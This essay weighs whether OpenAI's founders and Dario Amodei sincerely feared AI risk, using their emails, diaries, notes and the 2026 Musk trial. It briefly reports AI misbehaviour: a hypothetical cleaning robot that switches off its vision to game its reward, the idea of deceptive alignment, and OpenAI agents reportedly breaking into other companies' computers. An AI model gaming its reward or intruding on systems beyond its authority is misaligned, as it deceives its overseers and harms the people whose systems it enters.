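Altman then tried to hire Amodei. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the effort in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss in the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The two men had dinner at an Indian restaurant, and according to the article, Altman reassured Amodei by mirroring his concerns about safety. Amodei wrote in his notes that Altman wanted the laboratory to focus on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon as it can be".

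Amodei also went to a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, where Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a competitor to Google. According to the newsletter Big Technology, he thought about joining, felt unsure about such a new organisation, and joined Google Brain instead, one of Google's AI laboratories.

If the warnings were meant to recruit researchers, Amodei should have been easy to recruit. He cared about safety and had read Altman's argument before it was public. Yet he chose Google, the company Altman wanted to beat, so he evidently didn't think that working there was reckless.

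Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016, after ten frustrating months at Google. A year later he said he had moved because the researchers there were talented and it was a good environment for thinking about safety. OpenAI's mission may still have helped recruit him indirectly, by attracting those researchers.

### Safety as ordinary research

Just before leaving Google, Amodei published a paper on how AI systems cause accidents. His co-authors included Steinhardt and two researchers who would be his colleagues at OpenAI, Paul Christiano and John Schulman. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

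- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Oversight:** It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object.
- **Exploration:** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
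- **Unfamiliar settings:** Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The obvious solutions tend to fail. If designers penalise the robot for every change to its surroundings, it will try to stop people from changing things. They could instead compare each result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but stopping suddenly can be harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

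Amodei and colleagues expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. They set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. This was a sensible way to interest AI researchers, many of whom disliked talk of extinction, but it was unlikely to frighten anyone.

The paper took Amodei more working time than a speech would have, but publishing papers was his job. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him, records his view that the most valuable safety research helps to solve present-day problems. If he was right, a researcher who did not fear extinction would have had good reason to do the same work. The paper is therefore strong evidence that he cared about accidents but weak evidence that he feared human extinction.

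It also suggests that he had changed his mind. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published after the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt find failures like the smiley faces implausible. Less than three years later, they co-wrote a paper in which a robot hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. The robot is much weaker than Yudkowsky's machine, but it fails in a similar way, by pursuing what its makers rewarded instead of what they wanted. Big Technology writes that Amodei grew interested in safety at Google. The transcript shows that he was interested earlier, but working on such systems may have made the problem more real to him.

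### A tail risk and a race

Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei in July 2017 for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an episode of the podcast run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Amodei said that AGI would definitely arrive eventually and that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't destroy humanity. But he called this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely extreme, and disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it was the default outcome. He guessed there might be a better than even chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to it. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is still worth having if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

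OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start soon.

He also feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to finish first. In a passage Alexander quotes, Amodei said that everyone then working towards AGI thought safety was important. He wondered whether that would last once many more organisations saw how powerful AI was, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. OpenAI was already working with DeepMind to share safety research.

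These views are in tension with the case for founding OpenAI, which depends on Google being more dangerous than OpenAI. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind were "pretty similar" in their focus on safety, but he didn't conclude that founding OpenAI had been a mistake. He may have thought that a second laboratory was worth making safer once it existed.

### Why he didn't campaign

Amodei's quietness was partly deliberate. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with Karnofsky. Brockman said that AI's makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman came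 away believing that they didn't want the public to know.

Amodei also had a personal reason not to turn people against AI. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that was then about 50 per cent fatal. Within four years, doctors could cure 95 per cent of cases. Amodei told Big Technology that it makes him angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down.

Amodei's example shows that a person could take the danger seriously in 2015 and still decide against public alarm, so belief alone doesn't fully explain why Musk and Altman spoke out. Their larger audiences could explain the rest without any scheme. Musk could make the news with a tweet, and Altman had a widely read blog, while few people would have noticed a warning from a researcher at Baidu. Amodei became one of the most outspoken people on the subject after he had a company. By then he had a larger audience, a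 commercial interest and much more powerful AI to worry about, so the change in his behaviour doesn't show which of these mattered most.

### Sutskever's growing alarm

According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever considered catastrophic risk a legitimate but remote concern in OpenAI's early days. This matches his January 2016 email, in which he wanted the lab to become less open as AI came closer but did not think this was urgent yet.

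Sutskever grew more afraid as he came to believe AGI was near. A former employee recalled a staff meeting, apparently in 2023, at which he said that within a few years basically everyone at OpenAI would have to switch to safety work or they would be doomed. He also used to caution colleagues with the phrase "Feel the AGI", which OpenAI now prints on merchandise as a cheerful slogan.

A person can become much more alarmed without changing his mind about how dangerous AGI would be. Suppose he always thinks AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. If he gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, the risk for that decade is 1 per cent. If he later raises the chance of arrival to 50 per cent, the risk becomes 10 per cent.

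The same arithmetic applies to the 2015 warnings. When Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he was ranking it against other threats, so someone who put the chance of extinction at a few per cent could have written that honestly. His remark that June that AI would most likely end the world implies a much higher probability, which is another reason to treat it as partly a joke.

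Sutskever has had his own reasons to sound worried. In 2023 he was gathering evidence to persuade the board that Altman was unfit to lead OpenAI, and he now runs a company that advertises safety in its name. It raised $1 billion in late 2024, although Fortune (2026) notes that its co-founder Daniel Gross then left for Meta. But Sutskever voiced alarm before that company existed. When he told OpenAI's staff to prepare to drop their other work, he was chief scientist there, and OpenAI was making its money from that work.

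### Amodei's notes on Altman

The New Yorker article draws on more than two hundred pages of documents connected with Amodei, which colleagues had passed around Silicon Valley. They include notes he kept for years, titled "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked "Private: Do Not Share". Someone who writes that instruction has at least imagined other readers, and a person in a long dispute with his colleagues may keep notes to build a case.

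Amodei had plenty of grievances. Hagey and Jin report that he felt Altman played down his contribution, and that he was angry when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Obama without telling him. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and became a competitor. Anthropic's staff call its marketing strategy the "healthy alternative", and in 2026 he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues. The Information reported that OpenAI's board approached him in 2023 about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, though the idea didn't get far.

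The most useful entries are those that other people can check. Amodei says that in 2019 he found a clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft that let Microsoft block mergers. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and help it instead, and he thought the clause betrayed that promise. He says Altman denied the clause existed, even though it was in the text, and that he read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember this. Others can check such an account by reading the contract and asking the colleague, whereas Amodei's conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" is an opinion.

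Other colleagues reached similar opinions. Fortune (2025) repeats Karen Hao's reporting that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, both doubted in 2023 that Altman should lead OpenAI to AGI. They too have since founded competing companies, but they still worked for him when they expressed these doubts.

These doubts concern Altman's honesty with his colleagues, mostly years after the warnings, and someone who misleads people about a contract can still fear human extinction. The line in Amodei's notes about focusing on safety as soon as possible bears most directly on 2015. A competitor inventing evidence would probably have written something more damaging, though Amodei may have misremembered the conversation if he wrote it down after he and Altman fell out.

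### When a belief becomes useful

When Anthropic was new, Amodei's reputation for caution helped it raise money as well as recruit. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was interested in AI safety, invested a reported $500 million of his company's money. Other members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, also invested. Amodei kept Bankman-Fried off the board and gave him non-voting shares. Amodei says he mainly promised investors in general leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. By mid-2025 Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

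Critics have also accused Amodei of wanting control. Some people at OpenAI thought he was using safety to take over the company. After Amodei called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had a financial interest in selling them, said Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie.

The recruitment and regulatory explanations therefore fit Amodei since 2021 at least as well as they fit Musk and Altman in 2015. But he had nothing to promote when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, so he can't have taken up the subject for Anthropic's benefit. Musk and Altman may also have believed in the risk before it was useful to them, but Altman has no equivalent of the 2013 transcript.

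Sutskever and Altman watched the same systems improve at the same company, but Sutskever became more alarmed while Altman's public statements became more optimistic. In February 2015, however, Altman had no AI systems to learn from and no customers to reassure, so his later optimism is poor evidence of how frightened he was then.

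## The 2017 fight over control and what private records show

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI fell out over who would control it. They argued mostly in emails and text messages, and one of them wrote about it in a diary, so more is known about their private motives in that year than in 2014 or 2015. But people's motives can change in two years, especially when they have more to gain.

The quarrel began over money. OpenAI was teaching a program to play the video game Dota 2, and researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of machines. Sutskever told Musk in June that a big cluster of computers had previously only let Google run more experiments, so a university could still compete, but that it now allowed much larger experiments. In July he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. That figure was more than seventy times what donors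 gave the nonprofit between 2015 and 2020. He also wrote that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". OpenAI published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), during the lawsuit.

A company might raise that much by selling shares, and Musk did not object to creating one. He had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit as early as November 2015. According to Brockman, Musk said in July 2017 that the nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. When OpenAI's program beat the world's best Dota players one-on-one in August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

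The founders could not agree on who would run the company. Musk and Altman each wanted to be chief executive, and Musk also wanted to own more than half of the company. Local News Matters reported from the trial that Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11 per cent each. Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted 80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026) describes Brockman's testimony that Musk rejected one proposed division of the shares with the words "I decline". He then walked out with a painting of Sutskever's and said he would withhold new funding.

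After the talks collapsed, Musk argued that OpenAI should join Tesla, but its staff didn't want to work there. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

OpenAI says Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls that when Musk's partners asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

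These are the recollections of Musk's opponents. If they are right, he wanted more from OpenAI than protection against extinction. He had said in 2014 that a dangerous AI would follow people to Mars, so he can't have wanted a city there as a defence against it. But he could have wanted the city and also feared AI.

In the plan they agreed on in June 2015, neither Altman nor Musk asked to run the laboratory. Altman suggested five governors and thought whoever ran the team probably shouldn't be one of them. Two years later, both wanted to run it. Their ambitions may have grown as AGI seemed to come closer, or they may have kept them quiet in 2015.

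### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had written, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept serious concerns to themselves because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed company gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk had told them that their greatest power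 was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity that a program tries to minimise. They meant that they didn't know what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

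Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Altman for almost two years and were negotiating their own futures with him. If they couldn't tell what drove him, nobody can be very confident of his motives from two blog posts. They were questioning his priorities, though, and a person may fear AI and still care more about his career. They also credited Altman with holding firm over long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue. This counts in his favour, although resisting Musk also kept the top job open for him.

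The email is strong evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman believed, because they were telling Musk, their main donor, something he did not want to hear. They had reason to expect a bad reaction, since three weeks earlier he had called a message from Shivon Zilis, then his go-between with OpenAI, "very annoying". Her message said their one non-negotiable demand was that no single person should end up with absolute control of AGI, though it also listed several other questions. In the email, they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had made them careless about control, and compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

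Musk answered nine minutes later, writing, "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. He did not respond to the charge about dictatorship.

A week earlier, Musk had partly answered this concern in an email about the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to twelve members, or to sixteen if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and he would appoint a quarter of the sixteen. If all the other members they had chosen opposed the founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose". An aspiring dictator would not normally propose such a board. But Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would give up control once the company was close to AGI, and his good intentions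 in September could not guarantee that he would.

Altman replied to "Honest Thoughts" with one line, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the published emails, he doesn't answer the questions about his motives. Two days later, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the other two, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to think.

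By November Altman was less attached to the nonprofit. In Brockman's notes of a meeting, Altman says that if Brockman and Sutskever won't be happy with it, they should "figure out the b-corp", meaning a company with a legal duty to pursue a public benefit as well as profit. He describes his views as weakly held. He may have been flexible, or he may have been telling his partners what they wanted to hear. He later became chief executive, after promising to step down if Sutskever and Brockman both asked him to. All three have confirmed the arrangement, which Brockman called "purely altruistic" on Altman's part.

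### Greg Brockman's diary

Brockman has kept a diary on his laptop since 2010 to think through decisions. *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, a Wall Street Journal column by Cohen, reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman in court what audience he had written it for, he said, "Myself." No other record from the founders had so small an intended audience, and its embarrassing entries suggest that he wasn't writing to impress future readers.

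Brockman's most quoted line is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates it to August 2017, when the founders, including Musk, were planning a for-profit company. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places it days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that timing would look much worse. The assurance that the judge cited dates from late September, so if August is right, Brockman was thinking about a fortune before he gave it. He testified that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't.

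In another entry from about that time, Brockman wrote, "Happy to not become rich on this, so long as no one else is." The founders were then discussing how to divide the shares, and the line reads more like a wish for fairness than greed. But the condition he attached suggests that he did care about money.

The line that mattered most in the lawsuit comes from Brockman's entry of 6 November. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, which meant giving him two more board seats, staying for a fixed period and promising not to poach staff. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

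OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints a longer extract and argues that Brockman was deciding not to make a promise he might break. The next lines support this, because in them he drafts something he could honestly say instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

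OpenAI's explanation is less convincing for another line in the entry. Brockman predicted a nasty fight if they went for-profit, in which Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI says the two men didn't hide their preference for a for-profit from Musk, but the word "correctly" suggests Brockman thought the accusation would be true.

The judge compared the line about a lie with a September email from Zilis to Musk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Zilis wrote that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit, and that he and Sutskever knew they would need to give a guarantee. Musk could therefore see that they had not yet given one. In January 2018, less than three months after concluding in his diary that "we truly want the b-corp", Brockman told Musk that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit.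 He was probably less than frank with Musk that winter, while trying not to lie outright. The jury did not have to decide the point, because it found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

In his private notes, Dario Amodei recalled pressing Brockman about his priorities and hearing that he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this, and Amodei wrote as a colleague with grievances who later became a competitor. Brockman's diary confirms that he thought about money. CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial* also quotes him writing that autumn of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondering whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Those lines suggest that he wanted to escape Musk's control, which is not quite the same as wanting power. He also worried in the diary about being morally bankrupt,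 which he probably wouldn't have done if money and power were his only priorities.

### Brockman's doubt about Musk

In November Brockman also doubted whether Musk meant what he said about AGI. He noted that Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars, and asked himself why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything. Brockman was privately applying the costly-signal test to his own partner.

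Musk gave OpenAI only a tiny part of his fortune, which fell short of his words. But he also thought OpenAI could not raise the $10 billion it would eventually need. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant to Google without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." However frightened he was, he had little reason to spend his fortune on a laboratory that he expected Google to beat.

So Musk's reluctance to pay is weaker evidence against him than Brockman's question suggests. It also bears more on how soon he expected AGI and what he would sacrifice for it than on whether he thought AGI was dangerous.

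### What 2017 can say about 2015

The fight over control is good evidence that Musk and Altman wanted to be in charge, and that Brockman wanted to be rich if others were going to be. It is much weaker evidence about whether any of them believed in the danger. A founder who expects AGI to be enormously powerful will want control of it whether he fears what others would do with it or looks forward to using it himself.

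The founders' talk of an AGI dictatorship shows that they took AGI's power seriously. But, like Musk's emails about DeepMind, it expresses a fear of dictatorship, which is different from a fear of extinction. To the extent that the founders were arguing over which person would control AGI, their dispute is weaker evidence that they feared humans would lose control of it.

Two private remarks are closer to the original warnings. In a call with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI". In January 2018 Brockman urged Musk to support more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He added that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. Both men were speaking to a donor who already held such views, which weakens the evidence, but they were also discussing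 what OpenAI should do.

Brockman's email also supports the recruitment reading. He listed safety work under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". Musk had said in the September call that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. Both men saw OpenAI's virtue as an asset, and Brockman wanted to keep it partly by being virtuous and partly by being perceived that way. But when he described what had worked on potential donors and investors, he mentioned persuading them that AGI could arrive within ten years and didn't mention frightening them.

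One item on the same list supports the regulatory reading. Brockman wanted OpenAI to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice" because officials often mistrusted what companies told them. That would have given OpenAI influence over any rules, but he proposed none, and nothing in the passage suggests that he wanted the influence in order to hold back Google.

Altman is the hardest of the founders to judge from these records, because he says little in them about the danger and his closest partners' question about his motives went unanswered. The 2017 documents are a reason to doubt that AGI was always his first priority, but they hardly change the case that he was sincere about the risk when he wrote his first essay.

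### What each side chose to publish

Lawyers and publicists selected most of what the public can read about the quarrel. Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of the diary and quoted the lines that helped him. OpenAI responded with longer extracts, which also have cuts. It also has a web page that it says "collects the facts and key events" for people who want to examine them. The page attributes Musk's conduct to jealousy.

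Both sides quoted words that look different in context:

| Who quoted them | Words quoted | What the longer record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawyers | OpenAI was to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a company of that kind |
| Musk's lawyers | "we truly want the b-corp" | The same entry ranks a well-funded nonprofit second, ahead of quitting |
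| OpenAI | Musk would "unequivocally have initial control" | He wrote that this would "change quickly" |

OpenAI printed Musk's whole email beneath its summary, so anyone who reads the email in full can correct the impression the summary gives. Readers can't check the diary excerpts this way because the other pages are unpublished.

The subject of the lawsuit also affected which extracts were published. Musk was suing over a broken promise and a fortune, so both sides searched for passages about the nonprofit and money. If Brockman had written about fearing extinction, they might have considered it irrelevant. The published extracts contain little about such fear, but that is weak evidence that he felt none.

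Musk had accused Altman of feigning altruism, so his lawyers had reason to look for evidence that the founders' fear of AI was insincere, such as a private joke about the gullible people who shared it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive evidence after two weeks of testimony, and the published extracts contain no such joke. Suppose that a founder who privately thought the danger was imaginary had a one in three chance of revealing this in writing, and that the lawyers would have found and used it. The absence of any such admission would then multiply the odds that he believed in the danger by 1.5. That is a modest increase, and it is smaller for Altman than for Brockman, because the diary is Brockman's.

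The entries in Brockman's diary that are most useful for judging the early warnings may be ones that neither side had much reason to quote. The diary goes back to 2010, so it probably covers the months in 2015 when he left Stripe, met Altman's other recruits and decided to help start OpenAI. He may have recorded what Altman told him about the danger of AI before there was a company to fight over.

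## Later conduct and the 2026 trial

Musk and Altman left a much longer public record after 2015 than before it, so people often judge their early warnings by what they did next. Musk later founded a company that sells AI. Altman's company promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, according to some of its own staff, delivered a small part of that. Neither fact proves that the warnings were insincere, because people can fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold.

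### When later behaviour is evidence

At least four explanations could fit a founder who once warned about AI and later behaved carelessly:

| Explanation | When his conduct would change | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| He never believed the warning | It wouldn't, because he was careless in private from the start | No early sacrifices, and perhaps private jokes about the danger |
| He changed his mind | After new evidence about AI | He can explain what persuaded him, and says the same in private |
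| His incentives changed | When customers, investors or rivals appeared | He is still afraid in private but quieter in public |
| His will is weak | When a promise falls due | He makes expensive promises in earnest, then delays or trims them |

By 2023, a founder who never believed the warning might act the same way as one who sincerely believed it at first but whose incentives had since changed. They would differ mainly in how they behaved before those incentives arrived, so we would still need the records from 2015 to tell them apart.

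Later carelessness also becomes weaker evidence of insincerity as the years pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere founder has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing his fear and looking careless from then on, while an insincere founder looks careless 90 per cent of the time. After one year, carelessness is nine times as likely from the insincere founder. After eight years, 57 per cent of sincere founders would look careless too, so the ratio falls to about 1.6, and after eleven years it is 1.3.

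Good behaviour in later years is likewise weaker evidence of earlier sincerity, because a founder who gives something up for safety in 2026 may have started to worry only that year. Later conduct is more useful when it repeats something he did in 2015, because a habit is more likely than a single lapse to date back to the time of the warnings.

### Musk and xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. A pause would have held OpenAI back while Musk, who had no training runs to pause, hired researchers and bought chips. This fits the regulatory reading better than anything he did in 2014 or 2015. But thousands of people with no laboratory also signed the letter, and refusing would have been odd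 for a man who had warned about AI for nine years.

Musk could still have been afraid of AI when he founded xAI. Altman had argued for building advanced AI before Google did, and the same argument would justify competing with OpenAI if Musk had come to distrust it. It would also have been a convenient argument if he couldn't bear to be left out.

xAI's for-profit status is harder to explain. According to Axios, Musk told the jury in 2026 that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, was in the "quiet period" before a public share sale, when securities rules limit what a company can say.

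Musk would hardly have set up xAI as he did in 2023 if he had believed then that profit made AI deadly. But his 2014 warnings were mostly about AI regardless of who built it, and in November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. The way he set up xAI therefore casts more doubt on the theory he offered the jury than on the sincerity of his early warnings.

xAI's products don't suggest unusual caution either. Axios notes that its chatbot Grok has posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. Musk also conceded in court that xAI had "partly" used distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, to train Grok on OpenAI's models. A company in a hurry to catch up might do that whether or not its owner feared extinction.

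Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, implied in cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in control. Much of the record fits this, since Musk worried about DeepMind under Google and about OpenAI under Altman. But in August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that would have covered xAI, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. Both measures would also have restrained OpenAI, so supporting them was not purely against his interests. Still, if he had only wanted to hurt OpenAI, he could have attacked it without inviting limits on his own company.

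### Altman's changes of tone

In the summer of 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official investigated, found no evidence of the project, and concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. Altman used the same comparison with people who cared about safety, but to argue for caution and international cooperation. He says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts exactly that way.

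If the official is right, Altman exaggerated a danger to raise money less than two years after OpenAI's launch. That is close enough to 2015 to make his statements from that year less trustworthy. But the danger he described was a Chinese competitor, and he may have exaggerated it while still believing his earlier warnings about AI.

Altman also used his worry about AI to recruit. In late 2022 he emailed a doctoral student at Berkeley who had co-written a paper on "deceptive alignment", the possibility that an AI behaves well in tests and then pursues goals of its own. Altman wrote that he was increasingly worried about such systems and was thinking of committing a billion dollars to the problem, perhaps as a prize. The student had heard "vague rumors about Sam being slippery", but the email persuaded him to take leave from his studies and join OpenAI. By the spring Altman had stopped talking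 about the prize.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it actually got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One of the team's researchers said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes the staff's account. It dissolved the team in 2024.

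The two percentages have different bases. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the staff described a share of what the company had when they worked there. If the total had doubled since July 2023, the promised amount would have been 10 per cent of it. But growth alone could explain a figure of 1 or 2 per cent only if the total had grown ten- or twentyfold in less than a year.

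When Leike complained to Murati, the technology chief, she told him to stop pressing because the July pledge had never been realistic. That suggests nobody had worked out how to keep it, although it doesn't show what Altman knew. Leike has called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". The leaders may still have meant it in July and lost their resolve when the company needed the chips for products.

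As with openness in 2015, the promise was broader than the plan behind it and helped OpenAI with its researchers. This is a reason to discount Altman's promises. A claim about how dangerous AI is differs from a promise because he doesn't have to do anything later to make it true.

People who have worked with Altman explain the pattern differently. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, says Altman sets up structures that would constrain him in the future, then does away with them when that future arrives. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thinks Altman can convince himself that his changing sales pitches are true, and doesn't see him as a Machiavellian villain. If she is right, he fits von Hippel and Trivers's description of a self-deceiver, and there may be no clear answer to whether he was sincere in any particular year.

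His public statements and actions since 2023 have often suited OpenAI, though not always:

| Date | What Altman or OpenAI said or did | Did it suit OpenAI at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency to oversee advanced AI and signs a statement on the risk of extinction | Partly: it won goodwill but invited rules |
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research | Yes, unless it paid in full |
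| June 2025 | Altman publishes "The Gentle Singularity" | Yes: it reassured customers and investors |
| April 2026 | He asks people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" | Yes, but somebody had just attacked his home |
| August 2026 | He complains about talk of doom | Yes: OpenAI still planned to sell shares that year |
| September 2026 | He drops the share sale for safety reasons and agrees that AI should develop more slowly | No, at least in the short run |
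| November 2026 | He and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Partly: the limits would bind OpenAI and its rivals |

"The Gentle Singularity" is the hardest of these to reconcile with his essays of 2015. He had warned then that progress might look slow and suddenly "go vertical". In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". By his earlier argument this should have been the most frightening moment, but he predicted that "we'll all get better stuff". He acknowledged that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with what people want, but his example was a social-media feed that keeps people scrolling. Years of working with fairly well-behaved chatbots could have changed his mind, as could having several hundred million customers. On a podcast the same year, though, he compared the work to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists asked "what have we done?"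 when they looked at their creation.

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman wrote afterwards that fear of AI was justified but that people should calm the debate. The attack gave him an obvious reason to say so that had nothing to do with business. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the plea hollow because Altman had spent a decade warning about AI and his company was fighting the laws that might address the dangers. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, cited OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and its support for an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

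This lobbying shows that OpenAI resisted several rules once it was a leader itself. One would expect that whether incentives had changed or he had never much wanted rules.

The turn in September 2026 came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers. The break-ins would have alarmed anyone sincerely worried about AI risk, but they also gave OpenAI a strategic reason to look responsible. Giving up a share sale is an expensive way to do that, although the company might have had trouble selling shares after such an incident anyway. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman said in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they have not yet had to make that choice.

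### The "long con" and what became of the fraud claims

Musk alleged in his federal lawsuit that Altman had "assiduously manipulated" him in a "long con". According to the lawsuit, Altman mirrored Musk's views in 2015 and used Musk's fear of AI to obtain his money and name for a charity that Altman later turned into a business.

The allegation combines two claims, that Altman pretended to share Musk's fear and that he misled Musk about the nonprofit. Either could be true without the other, so proof that he broke a promise would not have settled whether he believed his own warnings.

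Musk pleaded 26 claims in November 2024, but most never reached a jury. In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed three claims, including two for racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In January 2026 she refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, although Bloomberg reports that she considered the evidence unclear. By April, OpenAI (2026) told the court, four claims against it and its founders remained: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Constructive fraud means misleading someone to whom one owes a duty, even without intending to deceive them.

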